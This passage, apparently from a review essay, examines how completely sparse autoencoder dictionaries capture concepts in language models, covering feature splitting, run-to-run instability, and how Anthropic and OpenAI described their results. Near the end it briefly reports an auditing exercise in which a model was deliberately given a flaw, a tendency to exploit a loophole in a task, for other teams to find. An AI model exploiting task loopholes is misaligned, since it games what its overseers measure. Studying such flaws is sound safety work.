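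The board-game scores transfer least well to language models. The coverage of 0.48 for chess is a poor guide to coverage of boroughs, because a chess position combines many facts from a fixed set, while most concepts in language are absent from most passages. The game models also cannot be used to test the relation Templeton and colleagues found between coverage and very low frequency. They do show that a dictionary can lack features for concepts that are common, that the model represents linearly, and that the dictionary has plenty of room for.

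Some of the difficulties may be smaller in commercial models. A dictionary with millions of features is more likely to include both a general concept and its special cases, and a more capable model may represent concepts more cleanly. But these advantages are unconfirmed and would hold only on average, and *SAEBench* found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better features in the dictionaries it tested.

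## What larger dictionaries add, and what a missing feature means

Templeton and colleagues saw two changes as their dictionaries grew. The San Francisco feature divided into narrower ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with directions close to the San Francisco ones. The smallest dictionary had no such group, and even its nearest features seemed unrelated to earthquakes, so the larger ones appear to have added a concept it lacked. How much a bigger dictionary would help with the missing boroughs depends on how many of its extra features cover new concepts rather than split existing ones.

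### Moving features from one dictionary to another

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two effects by copying features from a large dictionary into a small one, a method they call stitching. An autoencoder's output is a sum of contributions from its features, so one can add a feature and measure how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if the feature carries information that the small dictionary lacks, and rises if the small dictionary already has that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

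Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the small dictionary has only a feature along (1, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding a feature along (0, 1) reduces the error to 0. Adding a second feature along (1, 0) instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 25.

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also used two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Because they could not test every combination of features, they compared each feature in a larger dictionary with the most similar direction in the smaller one. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

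When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding those features to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information accounts for about half of the improvement.

One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's errors were 2.52 and 2.23, so the difference was about half as large. Averaging over all 657 features gave a similar pattern.

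At this step, most of the growth filled gaps, but the smaller dictionary had only as many features as GPT-2 small has dimensions, so it had many gaps to fill. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. Repeating the test on Claude 3 Sonnet would also require a new dividing line, since the one for GPT-2 did not work for Gemma.

For the other features in the larger dictionary, the researchers swapped groups of similar features between dictionaries instead of adding them. The swaps usually reduced the number of features active on each token. By adding new features and then swapping the rest, the researchers could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and both additions and swaps lowered the error on average.

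### Features built from other features

Some features in the larger dictionaries were similar to several features in the smaller one. This is hard to explain as splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary sometimes combines simple features into more complex ones.

They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and would need only one. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the Sonnet penalty is proportional to 2 for the separate features and √2 (about 1.41) for the fused one. Both give equally good reconstructions, so training favours the fused feature whenever the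 dictionary has room for it.

To look for fused features in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

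The simpler directions explained only about 55% of the variance in the original ones. The rest could include something specific to Einstein, so the experiment does not show that GPT-2 represents him only as a famous German scientist.

A larger dictionary may cover more concepts on a list without capturing anything new in the model, because it can fuse several features into one. If Sonnet represented an uncommon animal by combining a few broader concepts, a small dictionary could reconstruct it from several features, while a large dictionary could give it its own feature. Finding an animal's feature only in the largest dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the smallest one missed something.

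### Broad features that disappear and return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account of what happens as dictionaries grow. They suppose that a model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that small dictionaries learn mixtures of atoms because they lack room to learn each atom separately.

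Their example is a family of three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one feature for the family learns something close to the pet direction, and that feature is active for every pet. With two features, the best solution is one for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat, so no feature is active for all pets. With three, the dictionary can learn all three atoms, so it again has a feature that is active for every pet.

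The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features. As the dictionaries grew, the best single feature for identifying texts about words starting with "a" at first became worse, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features.

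About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. The other 30% or so lacked a close match in at least one of them, which is compatible with some features splitting or fusing as dictionaries grow.

Peng and colleagues use their account to explain why, in the Sonnet dictionaries, the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, point in similar directions. They think each feature mixes a shared San Francisco atom with something specific to the place, and they predict that a dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would separate the two. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between features for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072. They have not tested the prediction on Sonnet, and they name the residual stream, where Anthropic trained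 its dictionaries, as a natural place to test the theory next.

### Many features on one structure

Mixtures are one reason a dictionary can have many features about the same thing. Another is that many features may accumulate on the curved or many-dimensional regions that Michaud and colleagues studied.

If β is smaller than α, so that features do pile up, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to

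$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

where *N* is the number of features, α describes how quickly concepts become rarer with rank, and β describes how quickly the loss on one region falls as it gains features. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.05, for example, an elevenfold increase in features would bring only about five times as many concepts.

Those values are within the range that Michaud and colleagues consider. They measured β at roughly 0.05 for points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. In two Gemma dictionaries, they found that how often a feature was active fell with its rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, their own formula for frequency has an exponent of −(1 + α), so the measured exponents would make α negative, and features would not pile up. They also caution that how often features are active may not accurately reflect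 how often concepts occur.

Feature directions give more direct evidence. If hundreds of features covered one small region, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in Gemma dictionaries. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. A dictionary for an image model had a larger share of nearly parallel features, though these may have been duplicates.

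When points varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders' loss levelled off once they had about two features per dimension. A filled-in ring in two dimensions would therefore need only about four features. Michaud and colleagues think such variation is realistic, since a concept can be strongly or weakly present.

### Three explanations for a missing feature

Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a feature for a concept may still contain information about it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A missing feature could also mean that the dictionary missed the model's direction for the concept, or that the model represents the concept without any single direction.

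A linear probe, the simple classifier described earlier, cannot by itself show whether a concept is a combination of other directions or has its own direction that the dictionary missed. Suppose the first number in an activation measures "large non-capital city" and the second measures "in New York state". Chicago is then (3, 0, 0), Albany is (0, 3, 0) and New York City is (3, 3, 0). A probe that adds the first two numbers gets 3, 3 and 6, so it separates New York City perfectly even though the city has no direction of its own. If the model did have a direction for New York City, the city's activation might be (3, 3, 2), and the same probe would still work.

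The reconstruction error is more informative. With features for the first two directions, the dictionary reconstructs (3, 3, 0) exactly but leaves a squared error of 4 on (3, 3, 2). If the error points the same way in many passages about New York City and is absent elsewhere, the dictionary has probably missed a direction. In a real case, the smaller dictionary lacked the "make sure" feature and did worse on exactly the text where that feature should have been active. In dictionaries with an L1 penalty, part of the error comes from shrinkage, which makes every active feature too weak. One would have to remove the part of the error that lies along those features before looking for a missing direction.

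Comparing similar concepts also helps. Buffalo, like New York City, is a fairly large, non-capital city in New York state. If the model relied on those two properties alone, a probe could not tell the cities apart. For London boroughs, the equivalent is to compare text about Hackney with text about Islington, since any text about London would look different from unrelated text such as a recipe.

If the model has no single direction for a concept, a linear probe should fail on new text even though the model can answer questions about the concept. Suppose Sonnet placed the London boroughs at points on a flat map. A straight line could separate Havering, at the eastern edge, from all the others. No straight line could separate Islington from the boroughs around it, but a closed curve could. If a classifier that can draw such a curve succeeded and a linear one failed, that would point to this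 explanation. If both failed, the information might be at another layer or on a different token.

These tests could help show why a list check finds no feature for a concept such as Hackney. Sonnet may have a direction for Hackney that the dictionary has no feature for, which would make the dictionary incomplete. Or Sonnet may build Hackney from other concepts that do have features, in which case an auditor could still recover it by reading several features together. Templeton and colleagues found features for 60% of the boroughs, but this does not distinguish between these explanations for the other 40%.

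### Searching for rare concepts directly

Someone who already knows which rare concept matters can look for it without a billion-feature dictionary. For example, they can change the text used to train a dictionary, as Anthropic's researchers did with text about biological weapons.

Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest how much the choice of text matters. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia data and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions that capture the most variance. The features that recurred tended to be common in both collections. This is encouraging for specialist dictionaries, because a concept rare in general text can be common in a medical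 or legal collection. It also means that a specialist dictionary of the same size would probably lose many of the general dictionary's features, so it would supplement the general one.

Specialist collections are often small, so it matters how much text a dictionary needs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and their best single features were about as good at detecting labelled concepts. But for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

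A specialist dictionary trained on a small collection of text could pass the usual tests even if most of its features depended on the particular training run. If it had no feature for some rare toxin, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the toxin, since training on more text might produce different features.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting unusual activations by repeatedly choosing ones far from those already selected, instead of sampling at random. In 79% of comparisons, the resulting features got better scores for automated explanations, but reconstruction was generally worse. The method might favour rare concepts without anyone having to name them in advance, though an activation can be unusual for reasons other than a rare subject. Their tests do not measure coverage of rare concepts.

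The other option is to skip the dictionary and train a probe on labelled examples of the concept. In the chess experiments, a probe worked well for detecting whether a player could give check, a property the dictionary mostly missed.

Rare concepts are harder to probe for because a probe needs examples, and an element that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only about 1,000 times in 10 billion. With few examples, a probe can succeed by accident. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points in general position, however they are labeled, so it could find a direction even for a random selection of passages. Only its performance on passages held back from training would show whether the direction was real. Like a list check, a probe can find only concepts that someone has already named.

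### Training the same dictionary twice

All the coverage figures so far rest on the assumption that another training run would find roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only an autoencoder's random starting weights.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers had to match the features in one dictionary to those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7.

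Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M with 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a given dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside words. A concept can therefore have a clear feature in one run but be missing from another.

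Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, which favors Sonnet's dictionaries, which used L1, over GPT-4's, which used TopK. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, 94% of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. But those dictionaries had fewer than 100,000 features, which is too few to assume the figure holds at 34 million.

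The effect on a list check depends on whether each run finds the same boroughs. Suppose each of the 32 boroughs independently had a 60% chance of getting a feature in any run. The number found would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 boroughs between runs, or nine percentage points. Two runs together would cover about 84% of the list, and three would cover 94%. But if the same 19 boroughs always got features, every run would give 60%, and combining runs would add nothing. One run cannot distinguish these cases. The first case would suggest that Sonnet has directions for nearly all the boroughs and that each dictionary misses some by chance.

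Real dictionaries seem to fall between these extremes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starts and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%.

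Unstable features, which rarely reappeared across runs, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Word fragments came up in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of explanations of stable ones. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting stability across runs alongside reconstruction loss.

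Gerasimov and colleagues also found that each run's unstable features together spanned much the same region of the activation space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region spanned by stable features. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. So the dictionaries often divide the same region in different ways. A borough could lose its feature between runs even though the new dictionary still captured the same information, spread over features that a rater would not recognise.

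### When a dictionary can be unique

Differences between runs could mean that training is imperfect, or that several dictionaries describe the activations equally well. Mathematicians studied the second possibility long before anyone applied it to language models. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a sparse description using at most *m* directions is unique if

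$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$$

where the spark of a dictionary *D* is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The reason is simple. If two different descriptions gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*m* directions that added up to zero, which the condition rules out.

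This condition makes the feature activations unique once the dictionary is known, but learning the right dictionary requires further assumptions. Checking the condition is computationally intractable for large dictionaries. The same paper discusses a theoretical result showing that a TopK autoencoder meets the condition if its reconstruction is perfect, but the reconstructions from Sonnet's dictionaries, for example, were far from perfect.

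Peng and colleagues prove a broader result for activations that are sparse sums of atoms and include sufficiently varied combinations of them. Any smaller dictionary that reproduced those activations exactly would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. They also show that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will still recover the most common ones, but the proof guarantees relatively few. If frequencies fell as the 1.5th power of rank, the number guaranteed would be proportional to the cube root of the dictionary size. For 131,072 features, the cube root is about 51. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

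*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* thus offers a reason to expect separate training runs to converge on the same features, while the results from Paulo and Belrose show how far ordinary training can be from doing so. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tries to reduce this gap. It defines a method as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations. The requirement on activations matters because the paper proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same text. Checking a dictionary against a list of concepts relies on which features are active, so the result could change even if the directions did not.

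The study changed the standard TopK design in three ways. It allowed negative activations, so one direction could represent both a property and its opposite. It added a penalty that kept directions used together nearly perpendicular. It also replaced the one-step encoder with an encoder that refines its answer over five steps.

On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.61 with standard TopK and 0.999 with all three changes. On activations from Pythia-160M, the full design was no more consistent than standard TopK (0.80 against 0.81). Allowing negative activations without the other two changes did best, at 0.87. Because the full design had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, the researchers concluded that the encoder was capable of better reconstructions and that the remaining obstacle was the training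 process.

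## How the developers and their readers described the results

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a technical paper and a shorter announcement for the public. Both companies acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete, but readers could form quite different impressions depending on which document they read and how much of it.

### Anthropic's paper in 2024 and 2026

Templeton and colleagues list six key results at the start of their paper. One is that a dictionary has to be larger to include features for rarer concepts, which they call "a systematic relationship". This presents coverage encouragingly, as a rule for reaching rarer concepts. The list leaves out the finding that the largest dictionary lacked features for things Sonnet knew. The 60% figure for the London boroughs appears much later, in a subsection on completeness.

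That order is defensible because the frequency result is based on three dictionaries and at least 400 concepts, while the borough result is one number for one list of 32. But someone who read only the key results would not learn that Sonnet could recite the list of boroughs even though its dictionary had features for barely more than half of them.

The number of features is also easy to misread. Templeton and colleagues call their largest dictionary "34M", after the number of features they built it with. In the section on training, they report that about 65% of those features were dead, and they give the figure of about 12 million alive features in parentheses in the discussion of completeness. A reader who takes 34 million to be the number of features found in Sonnet will overestimate it almost threefold. The name makes sense to researchers, because a dictionary's size largely determines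 the cost of training.

In their section on limitations, the researchers write that it is "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They say that doing so in every layer would take an untenable amount of computation, and they suggest two ways to reduce it. One is to make autoencoders more efficient, for example with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs on each input. The other is to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would change the model's output.

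In May 2026, the team posted a PDF version of the paper to a preprint server, with an abstract that the 2024 web page lacked. In the abstract, Templeton and colleagues write that they trained autoencoders with "up to 34 million features" and that "our suite of features is incomplete". They add that they lack rigorous ways to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They do not give the number of alive features there. The passages on completeness and on the compute needed to find every feature are unchanged from 2024, including the boroughs example and the phrase "orders of magnitude". The new version therefore adds no evidence about coverage, but it now mentions the incompleteness in the first paragraph.

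### Anthropic's public announcement

In its announcement for general readers, Anthropic wrote that it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented inside Claude Sonnet, and called the work the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. The phrase "millions of concepts" equates features with concepts. Nobody has counted the distinct concepts, but there are probably fewer of them than alive features, since San Francisco alone had eleven features in the largest dictionary.

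The announcement's examples are all features that the researchers found, including San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the announcement lists features for Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Lithium is a slightly misleading example because the paper uses the chemical elements to show that rarely mentioned ones had no feature. The announcement could have explained this pattern in a sentence by naming a missing element beside lithium. It also does not mention the London boroughs.

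Near the end of its announcement, Anthropic describes the shortfall more bluntly than the paper does. It calls the features "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model" and says finding the full set with current techniques would be "cost-prohibitive", because it would take vastly more computation than training the model did. The paper calls the shortfall only "quite likely" and specifies that its estimate of the computation covers all layers. The announcement omits both qualifications and gives no example of a missing concept.

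Other changes of wording made the results sound stronger. Templeton and colleagues describe it as "one hope" that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", to reveal whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They add that this requires the analysis to hold on inputs unlike those in the training data. According to the announcement, the techniques "can provide" such a test set, a claim that depends heavily on coverage. The announcement also describes the features as "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world, citing experiments in which manipulating some of them changed Sonnet's behaviour as expected. Those experiments covered a small selection of features, and the 2026 abstract treats faithfulness as an open problem for the set as a whole.

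Anthropic's later handout, *Interpretability info sheet*, refers to "many millions of features" represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet. This is accurate with or without the dead features.

### OpenAI's estimate of billions or trillions

OpenAI published its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, on 6 June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's. Its subtitle describes "16 million oft-interpretable patterns", and its first paragraph defines features as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable". The announcement lists as a limitation that many features activate with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seem to represent.

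OpenAI wrote that mapping all the concepts in a leading language model might take "billions or trillions of features", which would be challenging even with its improved methods. It did not explain how it arrived at this range. A dictionary with a billion features would be about 60 times the size of the GPT-4 dictionary, and one with a trillion would be about 60,000 times the size.

Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed grows as $n^{0.65}$, where *n* is the dictionary size. If this holds for larger dictionaries, and computation is proportional to features multiplied by tokens, then computation grows as $n^{1.65}$. A billion features, the lower end of OpenAI's range, would take about 900 times as much computation as 16 million. A trillion, the upper end, would take about 80 million times as much. These figures are only rough because the relation comes from far smaller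 dictionaries. A large company might be able to train a dictionary with a billion features, but a trillion is out of reach without a new method.

The announcement does not describe the 61 classification tasks. It mentions only that the researchers introduced several new metrics for evaluating feature quality. Readers would have had to go to the paper to learn which concepts the dictionary covered.

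### Why 98.2% and 10% describe the same result

Both of OpenAI's publications report how well GPT-4 works when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's activations at a chosen layer. The researchers ran the model up to that layer, substituted the reconstruction, ran the remaining layers on it, and measured the loss on predicting the next token.

An older way of scoring this, usually called loss recovered, compares the result with what happens when the activations are replaced with zeros:

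$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, and the other two are its losses when the residual stream is replaced with zeros and with the reconstruction. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure, but almost any sensible reconstruction looks good compared with zeros. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed, which the later layers depend on, so the loss becomes enormous.

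Gao and colleagues preferred to measure a dictionary by the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss. For the GPT-4 dictionary, this was about 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's loss is 2.00, that replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 12.00, and that replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The loss recovered is 9.82 divided by 10, or 98.2%. But language models improve slowly with more training, and reaching a loss of 2.00 might take ten times as much compute as reaching 2.18. The remaining 1.8% would then correspond to nine tenths of the training compute.

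The 10% figure is based on extra loss, which comes both from missing concepts and from inaccurate values for the features the dictionary has. It therefore doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's concepts that the dictionary contains. Rare concepts hardly affect the loss, whether or not the dictionary contains them. The figure is more useful as a warning to auditors that someone who studies only what the dictionary preserves is studying a substantially weaker model than GPT-4.

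In its public announcement, OpenAI used the less flattering number, describing performance equivalent to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". This cannot be compared with Anthropic's result, because Templeton and colleagues report the share of variance explained, at least 65%, which cannot be converted into training compute without running the same experiment.

### How others reported the results

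Most reports on OpenAI's announcement followed OpenAI's own description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* reported 16 million patterns in "often human-understandable features", keeping a qualifier that the headline dropped. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* noted that finding features is only one step towards interpreting a model. On the day of OpenAI's release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recalled in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that Anthropic had extracted millions of understandable features, and he called OpenAI's result similar. That is a fair description of the method, but the two companies had tested coverage in different ways, so no one could tell which dictionary was more complete.

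Anthropic's paper drew more argument. Kevin Roose quoted Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, in the *New York Times* as saying that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", although many other challenges lay ahead. Olah may have meant the worry, described in the paper, that the method might not work on large models. The team said that finding every feature was still a roadblock.

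The sharpest criticism came from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, on the day of publication. In early May, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and would not achieve. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that it had achieved three of them. He praised its "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it had underperformed his expectations and that he was beginning to suspect "safety washing", which means presenting work as safety research mainly to improve one's reputation.

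He gave the paper a score of −0.74. Under his scoring rule, the paper earned 1 − *p* points for doing something he had given a probability *p*, and lost *p* points for not doing it. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the sum of his probabilities. The paper achieved three of the ten items, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, and the paper missed his forecast by less than one item. He said that everything he had thought more likely than not did happen.

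Casper's larger complaint was about the kind of evidence and how Anthropic promoted it. He thought the paper relied on illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations, and had not shown that autoencoders could beat other methods at a practical task such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He objected to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and noted that Anthropic did not put such work through peer review.

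Most of this criticism does not apply to the borough check. A cherry-picked demonstration starts from a feature someone has already found, but the borough check started from a list that exists independently of the dictionary. The researchers still chose which lists to test and report, but they could not choose which boroughs Sonnet's dictionary would contain, and they published a result that counted against them. In the discussion below the post, a reply apparently written by Casper proposed a similar approach for experiments on changing a model's behaviour, in which researchers would choose a set of changes in advance and then test whether they could produce them with a dictionary.

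Casper also suspected that promotion of this kind had contributed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem in AI. His post appeared on the same day as the paper, so the memo must have been a response to earlier work. One commenter thought this unfair, because Olah and the paper had both been clear that much remained unsolved, and blamed the investment firm that had made the claim. Casper replied that the team did a good job of noting what remained to be done, but maintained that sweeping claims about interpretable features contribute to the misconception.

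Others defended the paper's purpose. One commenter argued that it matters whether interpretability methods work on larger models, and that independent researchers can run many of the other experiments but not that one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a similar view in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024). He thought Casper's post was a useful corrective for people who had become overexcited, but considered its standard unreasonable. In his reading, Casper was asking whether the technique outperforms the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it works at all and what it can do. He was confident that the safety team was trying to make real progress. He found the *New York Times* article reasonably accurate, though he worried that it made the advance seem bigger than it was.

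Mowshowitz was one of the few readers to restate the coverage result. He took it to mean that the dictionary would probably have a feature for any real-world thing that came up often enough in text. This summarizes the frequency relation well, as long as "often enough" refers to the threshold for a particular dictionary. He also wondered how many working features remained to be found.

Mowshowitz also asked how far the paper showed typical results and how far it was a demonstration. He saw no claim that the researchers had taken random live features and consistently worked out what they meant. He overlooked that Templeton and colleagues compared their 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. But an average advantage over neurons does not show that most features have a clear meaning, so his doubt is still partly justified.

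Templeton and colleagues also compared features with probe directions for a few concepts. They built each direction by subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it, using the same examples that had led them to the feature. They could not interpret any of these directions, and adding them to the model's activations usually did not change its behaviour as expected, even where adding the feature had. This only partly answers Casper, because probes usually learn from many more examples. Templeton and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

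### Later estimates of what is missing

Two months after the paper, Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the Sonnet dictionaries in its July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Olah compared the features missing from the dictionary to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but whose effects they can observe. He noted that the dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about where streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, which he put at 13 million, for a total of over a billion.

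Olah added that models may have features for particular memorised passages, and that these features could be extremely numerous and extremely rare. He thought most features might be of rare kinds like this, although each would matter less because it is seldom active. He saw the critical question as whether anyone could make the method orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considered not impossible but very uncertain.

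The argument assumes that most things a model knows about have their own feature. Street crossings are a weak example, because a model could represent a crossing by combining features for the two streets. A coffee shop is a better one, although the model might represent it partly through features for coffee, the neighbourhood and small businesses. Olah himself is a simpler example. He wrote that Claude knew who he was, but that the team was a long way from finding a feature for him.

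The same issue of Anthropic's updates contains a follow-up on how reliably the Sonnet features respond, which the paper had largely left open. Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked whether the corresponding feature was active on the relevant ones. They tried four concepts that the paper had used as examples of clear features, but the Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the sample to test. The other three features did not perfectly match the loose concepts they were named after, such as "brain sciences", and there was some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

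Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", and that the company had found only a small fraction of them. He gave no calculation. His estimate agrees with Olah's, but both come from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The Sonnet paper also extrapolates to a billion, but that figure is the number of alive features needed to cover concepts of a certain rarity, not an estimate of how many concepts Sonnet contains.

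Amodei also described the Sonnet dictionary as having over 30 million features, a count that must include the dead ones. The table compares the figures people at Anthropic have given for this dictionary.

| Where the figure appears | Features | Dead features included? |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, abstract of 2026 | up to 34 million | Yes |
| Templeton and colleagues, section on completeness | about 12 million | No |
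| Olah, July 2024 | 13 million | Apparently not |
| Amodei, 2025 | over 30 million | Yes |

If Sonnet had exactly a billion concepts and each feature represented one of them, 30 million features would cover 3%, but the 11.7 million working features would cover only about 1.2%. Amodei's conclusion that the company had found a small fraction of the concepts holds either way, but his figure of 30 million makes that fraction more than twice as large as it would be if he had counted only working features.

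Amodei reported that Anthropic's research had since moved from single features to circuits, groups of features that show the steps a model takes to reach an answer. He also described an exercise relevant to Casper's demand for practical tests. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei did not claim that these tools worked better than other methods, the comparison Casper had wanted.

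Neither Olah's note nor Amodei's essay gives a new coverage figure for a list of known concepts, and the essay includes no measurement to support its remark that larger models are "more complicated still." The 2026 version of the Sonnet paper does not update the 2024 list check, so its figures still describe dictionaries for a model that Anthropic released in March 2024.
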